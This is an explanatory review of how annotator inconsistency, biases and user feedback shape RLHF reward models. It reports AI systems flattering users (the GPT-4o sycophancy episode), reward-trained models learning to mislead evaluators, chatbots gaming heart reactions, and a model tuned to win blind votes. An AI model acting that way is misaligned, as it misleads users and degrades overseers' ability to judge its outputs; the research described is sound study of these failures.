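| Annotator | Self-harm | Privacy | Ratio | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges mostly by topic | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | About 0.05 | 60 |
| Judges each request by its details | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | About 1 | 40 |

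Both people are consistent, but by this measure the second looks no better than random. The second is also more lenient, as in the real data. The correlation could therefore arise because some annotators treat whole topics as dangerous while others object only to particular requests.

The researchers' statistical model partly supports this explanation. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. After adjusting for those traits, about half of the remaining variation came from differences between topics, and only about a ninth from stable differences between people. The ratio therefore seems to depend more on the requests in a topic than on who rates them.

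Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on a prompt. They repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them scored the prompt above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) differed from those of the full group. When they drew only from the less consistent half, 11 differed. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of verdicts, but this figure seems to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

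Some of the 17 would probably have flipped anyway, because the dataset favors borderline requests and the analysis removed half of the annotators. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, most people in a random group of 50 of them will consider it not harmful more than a quarter of the time. A comparison with random halves would show how many flips to expect by chance. Without it, we can't tell how much inconsistency contributed. We also don't know whether the stricter verdicts are better, and the researchers say the effect of such filtering on reward models is unknown.

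Ghafouri and colleagues conclude in the published paper that much of current RLHF treats noise as signal. Their data better support the more cautious claim in the abstract on the conference's website, that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination".

### When a choice and a score disagree

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether choices and scores disagree for chatbot responses, as choices and prices did for gambles. They trained 33 computer science students for an hour, then had two of them judge each of 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Each student scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

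| Comparison | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both using scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, scores against direct choice | 60% | 0.50 |

The students' scores matched their own direct choices about as often as different students' direct choices matched each other. Students scored one response higher but chose the other only 12% of the time, and the remaining mismatches involved a tie in one format. Different items also looked difficult in each format, since few pairs caused strong disagreement in both.

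Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure different things. Their design can't separate such a difference from ordinary inconsistency in the students' answers, because no student repeated the same format. The students might also have changed 40% of their verdicts if they had made the direct choices twice. The study gives a rough idea of how often annotators have no preference. In direct comparisons, 20% of the answers were "no preference", and a form without that option would have recorded all of them as preferences.

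A larger study found a similar gap between formats within one sitting. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each person talked to four models at once without knowing which was which, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The top-rated model also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Changing tastes or fading memory can't explain the mismatches, because people rated and ranked conversations they had just finished.

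The same people seemed much surer of their general views. In 2023 they had described in their own words how an AI should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements two years later, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected what they wanted, although 47% made edits, mostly small. This was an easier test than Converse's, because people saw their old answers and only had to endorse them. Still, the result suggests that someone can have a lasting view of how an assistant should behave without having a settled opinion about which of four replies is best.

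### Position on the screen

Order effects in a comparison are easy to measure if the software places responses at random. Without an order effect, each panel in the four-model study would have held the favorite about 25% of the time. From left to right, the actual figures were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. Only the last panel had a significant advantage, with odds of holding the favorite 1.19 times those of the first panel.

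Language models show much larger position effects. When GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three model judges favored the second of two responses, one of them more than 60% of the time, while people had preferred it almost exactly 50% of the time. The human figure is useful evidence about position bias only if people saw the responses in that order. If researchers shuffled the responses afterwards, even a strongly biased group would come out at about 50%.

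An uneven split can also reflect a difference in quality. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the first responses had received higher scores when students rated them separately, so the researchers attribute the difference to quality.

There is little other evidence on position effects in human comparisons of AI text. The obvious test is to show a person the same pair again in reverse order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided this because annotators might remember their first judgment. Researchers can instead randomly assign the two orders to different people, which measures the average effect but doesn't identify which individuals are biased.

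If the advantage of the last panel carried over to a screen with two responses, the response on the right would win about 54% of comparisons between equally good answers. Placing the responses at random makes this bias almost harmless. Suppose response A scores one point higher than response B in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that unbiased annotators prefer A 73.1% of the time. Biased annotators would prefer A 76% of the time when it is on the right and 70% when it is on the left, or 73.0% on average. The bias would do lasting damage only if one model's answers always appeared on the same side.

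### A choice made 75% of the time

Training may not require settled opinions. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a gap of 1.10 between the scores of A and B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object that the same percentage can also reflect answers from people with no preference, or choices that follow wording or order, which a model should not learn.

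How much order and wording distort preference data depends on how annotators choose when they have no opinion. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators weakly prefer answer A, each with a 75% chance of picking it, and the other 30 have no opinion between A and a longer answer, B.

| What the 30 annotators do | Expected share choosing A | Score gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 67.5% | 0.73 |
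| Choose the longer answer | 52.5% | 0.10 |

Random choices make the preference for A look weaker but leave A ahead. If the 30 all satisfice by choosing the longer response, B, the preference almost disappears, and with 40 such people B would win. The weak preference is therefore usable when these people choose randomly, but not when they share a shortcut. Shuffling the responses cancels a shortcut based on position, because each response appears on each side equally often. It does not cancel a shortcut based on length, because B is longer on either side.

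## How rater errors enter a reward model and grow in training

A reward model learns from raters' wrong choices as well as their right ones. Errors that don't favor any kind of response shrink the differences between its scores. When errors do favor one kind, the reward model learns to score that kind higher, and training on those scores can turn a slight preference into near-constant behavior in the trained model.

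### Random errors make score gaps smaller

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a gap of 1.39 in the Bradley-Terry formula. A faulty form then flips 20% of the labels at random. The recorded share for A is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The first term is the votes for A that are recorded correctly, and the second is the votes for B that the form turns into votes for A. A 68% share for A implies a gap of only 0.75, but A is still ahead. In general, flipping a share e of the labels multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 - 2e, which is 0.6 here, so the preferred response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

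| Real preference for A | Real gap | Recorded preference after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.4% | 0.30 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Large gaps shrink the most. Even a unanimous preference shows up as 80%, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. Inconsistent annotators, by contrast, shrink all gaps in the same proportion. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving every gap reduces how often annotators label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

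A developer can make up for random flips with more data. If random errors flip 20% of the labels for a close pair, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to establish which answer people prefer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The reward still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely, probably because averaging out the noise took more samples.

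Experiments on real preference data show the same pattern. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, while the probabilities they assigned to the winning responses moved toward 50%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs from an Anthropic dataset and flipped different shares of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The simple formula predicts a halving at 25% for close pairs, between these two results.

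Wu also found a side effect that the formula does not predict. As random flips increased from none to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random flips do not favor long responses, so they would not increase this correlation for a perfect learner with unlimited data. A real reward model has limited data, and may rely more on easily detected features such as length when quality becomes harder to learn.

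Because accuracy changes so little, wrong labels can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but people found it only by inspecting the data months after its release. Annotators may not catch such mistakes either. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose one response from each pair, then sometimes presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch.

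### Systematic errors survive more data

Suppose now that annotators like answers that open with a word of sympathy. Let q be an answer's quality, let s be 1 if it has the sympathetic opening and 0 if it does not, and let b be the strength of the liking. The labels then follow

gap = (q_A - q_B) + b × (s_A - s_B)

If the answers are equally good, only A is sympathetic, and b is 0.3, A wins 57% of the time. With 100 labels, the estimated gap between their scores has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the developer can't tell whether there is a gap. With 10,000 labels, the margin is 0.04, and the developer can wrongly become confident that A deserves a score 0.3 higher. The extra labels reduce the random error but not the bias.

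Unlike random flips, raters' liking for A's style can reverse the ranking. If B is better by 0.2 in quality, A still leads by 0.1 overall and wins 52.5% of the time. The developer cannot determine from the choices alone how much of A's score comes from quality and how much from style.

A few biased examples can teach a reward model to prefer a style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed responses containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, leaving about 71,600 pairs. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in format, with the formatted version marked as the winner, and tested the resulting reward models on 200 other such pairs. When the added list examples made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, the share of tests in which the list scored higher rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold examples raised the preference for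 bold from 57.5% to 88%.

These examples were unusually easy to learn from. Format was the only difference within each added pair, the formatted version always won, and the rest of the data contained no lists or bold text that could have weakened the pattern. Real annotators favor a style less consistently, and their choices also depend on differences in content. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to prefer a style from very little data, but not that 500 ordinary labels from a biased annotator would have the same effect.

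### How a 57% preference becomes a 95% habit

After learning the scores, the developer trains the language model to earn high ones, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. At the best possible balance, shifting a little probability from answer B to answer A brings no further gain. The reward minus β × log(P_now/P_start) must therefore have the same value for both answers, where P_now and P_start are again the probabilities that the current and starting models give an answer. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

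P_now(A)/P_now(B) = P_start(A)/P_start(B) × exp((r_A - r_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the sympathetic one scores 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by exp(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20. After training, the model gives that answer 95% of the time, although annotators chose it only 57% of the time and it is no better than the other.

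The share grows because training rewards the higher-scoring answer rather than matching the annotators' proportions. A β of 1 would reproduce the 57% split exactly in this example. A smaller β exaggerates the split, and a larger one flattens it. The last column shows what happens to a real quality difference of 0.5 between two answers in the same style.

| Penalty strength β | Share of sympathetic answers, equal quality | Share of better answers, equal style |
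|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 62.2% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage from the bias, but it also prevents the model from learning to give better answers, because the penalty depends only on the distance from the starting model.

Random errors reduce the amplification. If flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the style gap from 0.30 to 0.18, the odds grow by a factor of only 6. But the developer may respond to the smaller scores by lowering β, which would restore the pressure on both style and quality.

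The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the gap exactly, that the language model can adopt any mix of answers, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, which makes the change smaller. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 for direct preference optimization and a starting penalty of 0.01 for a reinforcement learning algorithm. At 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds in the example by e³⁰, so stopping early is an important limit on the change. But a reward model might also exaggerate the gap, for example by adding three times as much reward for three sympathetic phrases as for one, even if annotators never saw such an answer and would have found it tiresome.

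The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the sympathetic answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same factor of 20 raises that to 17%. Training can therefore make a common habit nearly certain while leaving a rare one fairly uncommon. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model already used lists and bold text often. Training it by direct preference optimization made both more common, even when the reward model had learned from the data without added format examples.

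### Pooling annotators with different tastes

When annotators like different styles, their preferences do not simply cancel out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks responses by their average chance of beating the other responses in the dataset. This ranking is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

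Suppose 100 annotators compare a blunt, a tactful and a gushing answer:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Blunt | Tactful | Gushing |
| 40 | Tactful | Gushing | Blunt |

The blunt answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. The tactful answer loses to the blunt one but beats the gushing one unanimously, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives the tactful answer the highest score, even though most annotators prefer the blunt one. Without the gushing answer in the dataset, the blunt answer would come first. The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included.

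Comparisons also record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the few who qualify, the information is extremely valuable.

Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant, and 20% strongly prefer one that does. The reward model then scores the answer that mentions the grant 1.39 lower. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of mentioning the grant fall to about one in a million. An average of how much each answer helps people could favor mentioning it, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not contain enough information to recover that average in every case.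 The average can be recovered when people's differences from it are random and follow the same pattern for every response, which is the formal version of harmless noise.

Different instructions can have the same effect as different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The labels could be correct under each set of instructions, but the combined model's training data didn't show which instructions applied.

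### Errors shared under common working conditions

Annotators can also share an error because they work under the same conditions, such as the same supervisor, deadline or run of upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish two problems this can cause.

One is a shift in the average. Suppose stress affects 20% of judgments and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers. The overall share choosing that answer then rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points. Adding annotators does not reduce the shift if the same proportion of them work under stress, even if they never meet. A move from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two answers. With β at 0.1, this turns an even split into 77% against 23%.

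The other problem is correlation, which can mislead a developer even if the shared errors have no direction on average. The number of independent judgments that a workforce is worth is roughly

effective number = N / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of annotators, n is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between annotators in the same group. If each annotator makes one judgment, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

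The standard error of an evenly split vote is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. Such a dataset would show a split of 57 to 43 or wider about a third of the time by chance, and the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.3. Recruiting more groups would help if their errors differed, but adding people to the same five groups would barely help, because each new person would share their group's error.

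Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressing work leads annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate validation, but they have no data from preference annotation. Their example assumes a correlation between annotators that nobody has measured, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators. To test the idea directly, a company would have to compare its annotators' choices with records of their exposure to disturbing material and rule out changes in the tasks themselves.

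### When annotators favor agreement

Researchers have worked out the mathematics most fully for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it as the chance that a model endorses a false belief the user has expressed. For a single prompt, the ideal result of training is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M_agree / M_correct

M_agree is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its answers that correct the user. If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the ratio of M_agree to M_correct is again about 20. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 83% of the time afterward. A model that started at 0.1% would reach only 2%, so a high starting probability of correcting the user gives some protection.

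The averages of exp(reward/β) give great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 1. Corrections have the higher average score, 0.1 against 0.01, so a developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to make agreement less common. With a β of 1, agreement does become slightly less common, but with a β of 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and the odds of agreement rise about 81-fold.

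Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to annotators. When training pressure is weak, agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers score higher exactly when annotators favor agreement on average, measured in log odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer.

A majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee that the average log odds favor it. If an agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth, it wins 54% overall, but its average log odds are slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

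The researchers tested whether real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

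The 30% to 40% rate shows that on many prompts the reward models would push a language model in the wrong direction, whether because they favored agreement or because they could not identify the right answer. It does not show an overall bias toward agreement, since a reward model with no such bias and no ability to identify right answers would favor the endorsing responses about half the time.

The researchers also tested this push by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As they generated more responses, the selected one became more likely to endorse the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. This supports their account of how selection amplifies a tendency in the scores. They did not measure annotators' choices in these experiments, so the results do not show that annotators caused the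 tendency. For that link, they rely on Sharma and colleagues' finding that responses matching a user's beliefs are more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when people judge answers to their own questions. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may know it is wrong.

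### An experiment on approval and correctness

If reward models learn what looks right to people, training could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on reading comprehension and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

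The researchers trained two models for the reading task, one with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

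The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong, and how often they approved an output that was incorrect:

| Task and source of reward | All judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
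|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained on flawed rewards, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, again using the full three minutes in the reading task and writing slightly more tests in the programming task. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

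In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The language model received only the beginning, which left out the information needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions. It could therefore learn to give convincing answers, but seldom correct ones. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

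Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full passage and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, so they have not ruled out that better-designed training could also make people worse judges.

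The original experiment shows that training on a reward that can't measure correctness can produce wrong outputs that people find more convincing. It is much weaker evidence that annotators' mistakes cause this in ordinary RLHF. In the reading task, the missing passage could have produced the effect even if every human label had been right. In the programming task, the reward imitated how people check programs but came from automated tests.

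### Signals from users

Developers also train models on users' reactions. Unlike annotators, users react to answers in their own conversations, usually without seeing an alternative or following guidelines, and most never react at all. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer correctly shows that the user liked it, but a developer makes an error by treating it as evidence that the answer was accurate or good for the user.

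The clearest test of what such signals do is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a response. Users did so for only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Two separate reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had learned from annotators. The researchers then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts.

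In a live test, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. The tone became more cheerful, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Because users were randomly assigned and the versions were otherwise identical, the experiment shows that optimizing for hearts caused the increase. The researchers used annotators' labels as a counterweight but did not test those labels for errors in this experiment.

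The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. In a statement published soon afterwards, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

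A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved the model's memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

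OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

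OpenAI's account makes user feedback a plausible contributor but does not isolate the cause, because the company changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward. OpenAI also gave no evidence that paid annotators' errors were responsible and did not report how much of the main reward signal came from their judgments.

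## Hiding cues from annotators and evaluators

A developer can keep some distortions out of preference data by withholding the information that causes them, which researchers call blinding. In preference work there are four main things to hide:

| What the developer hides | Distortion this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote a response | Favoring a model for its reputation | Recognizable style, and halo effects from tone, length or formatting |
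| Whether a person or an AI wrote it | Marking a text up or down for its author | Guesses about the author |
| Which result the developer hopes for | Helping or resisting that result | Guesses based on guidelines, worked examples and rejected work |
| Other raters' scores | Copying the majority | Tastes and habits that raters share |

An annotator who sees that four colleagues chose response A may choose it too. Agreement then rises, but the fifth vote adds little evidence. Hiding the earlier votes prevents this.

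Researchers can also blind the people who check annotators' work. Hosking and colleagues could have asked outsiders to count the factual errors in confident and cautious responses, but they couldn't have hidden how confident each response sounded, because the tone was part of the text.

### The same text under a human or an AI label

Researchers can measure the effect of an author's identity by changing only the label on a text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg et al., 2024) collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers, who each chose between a human text and an AI text of similar length, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people and 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in many styles. Participants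 chose whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the intended style.

| Texts | Human text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |
| Literary exercises | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 0.28 |

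The last column uses the Bradley-Terry scale. True labels help the human text and swapped labels hurt it, so the effect of the label is half the difference between the two log odds. For the encyclopedia paragraphs, the log odds are 0.61 with true labels and -0.77 with swapped labels, so the effect is 0.69. That effect would split the vote between two equally good texts 67 to 33 in favor of the one labeled human. For the literary exercises, the split would be 57 to 43.

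Both experiments have weaknesses. Anyone who chooses between texts marked "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" can guess what the study is about, so the labels may also act as demand characteristics. Haverals and Martin's labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame may explain some of the effect. They repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI judges.

Label effects tend to look smaller when each person rates a single text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a 2026 paper by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The averages in the paper's *Online Appendix* imply that the label lowered quality ratings by about 0.14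 to 0.19 standard deviations in four of the early experiments. In another experiment, the researchers told some readers that an AI had written prize-winning stories that were actually by humans. The stories' appeal fell by 0.39 points, and it fell by the same amount when the label credited a person working with an AI. Giving the AI a name and a picture did not reliably reduce the penalty.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated written advice higher when it was labelled as human-written (d = 0.26), but they rated the AI's advice above people's advice under either label (d = 0.53). Hiding the author would have removed the effect of the label but not the larger preference for the AI's text.

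Other evidence suggests that the penalty is small and varies with the task. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on ratings of very short stories, though readers thought the stories labeled as human had taken far longer to write. The study divided 254 people among three conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the larger project. A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effects from 31 studies of news articles. It found that an AI label slightly reduced credibility, and reduced it more when a person had actually written the article.

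A broader meta-analysis covers people's reactions to AI, including robots and investment algorithms. Its undated results page, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average penalty of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effects, but the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from a penalty of 1.20 to a bonus of 0.78. The average penalty was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those since 2020. The penalty appeared when the alternative to the AI was a human expert, but not when it was a non-expert.

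A label can also make people worse at judging accuracy. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of social media posts about health. Labeling posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility ratings of true posts and often raised those of false ones.

### When authorship matters to preference data

Zhu and colleagues warn that a bias toward text labeled as human-written could affect RLHF. In most preference data, though, a model wrote both responses and the annotators know it, so a penalty for AI authorship would lower both ratings equally and cancel out, as a rater's severity does. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), supports this: people trusted Airbnb profiles labeled as AI-written less only when they believed they were seeing a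 mixture of human and AI profiles.

Authorship matters more when a developer mixes human answers into the data, or tests whether a model writes as well as a professional. Hiding the author is worthwhile in these cases, but people can still guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing the authors and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They tended to attribute the poems they liked to humans. The consent page had told them that the study concerned authorship, so they may already have been guessing as they read, before they gave their ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants strongly disliked comments shown without any information about their source, which suggests that some annotators will look for clues.

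For comparisons between models, the more important label is the model's name. The experiments above compared humans with AI and did not test whether people favor one model over another by name. Model judges do respond to names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts received 60% of preference votes under their true label and 18% under the label "Gemini". People may react less strongly, since in Haverals and Martin's study the human and AI labels moved AI judges' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14.

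Evaluators can still favor a particular model when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models judging medical answers ranked their own about 1.24 places too high when they could not see which model wrote each answer. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places. The researchers think the judges were responding to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. An annotator who uses one chatbot every day might similarly favor its style without recognizing it.

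### Blind voting and the Llama 4 dispute

Chatbot Arena is the best-known blind comparison of language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Hiding the models' names prevents only the bias that comes from knowing them, although *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that anonymity ensures "unbiased assessment".

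Voters can also get around the blinding by asking a model who made it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 Arena comparisons that included models' answers about their identity. A site can discard votes from conversations in which a model names itself, but it's harder to filter out votes from people who recognize a model by its emoji or the phrases it often uses. A company's own employees might be especially good at recognizing its models this way.

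In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed that a company can also tune a model to win blind votes. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model, in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The publicly released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

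The site, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its own policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and that the model's full name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score came from a different model than the one people could download.

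Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview, also quoted by Willison, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". Meta's reputation probably doesn't explain the high score, because voters did not see the company's name. Arena's *Sentiment control* reports that the experimental model dropped in rank after a statistical adjustment for style, sentiment and emoji, so its manner probably won it votes. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, and some voters may just enjoy cheerful answers. Their votes are a poor guide to which model is more accurate, and could not show how good the released version was.

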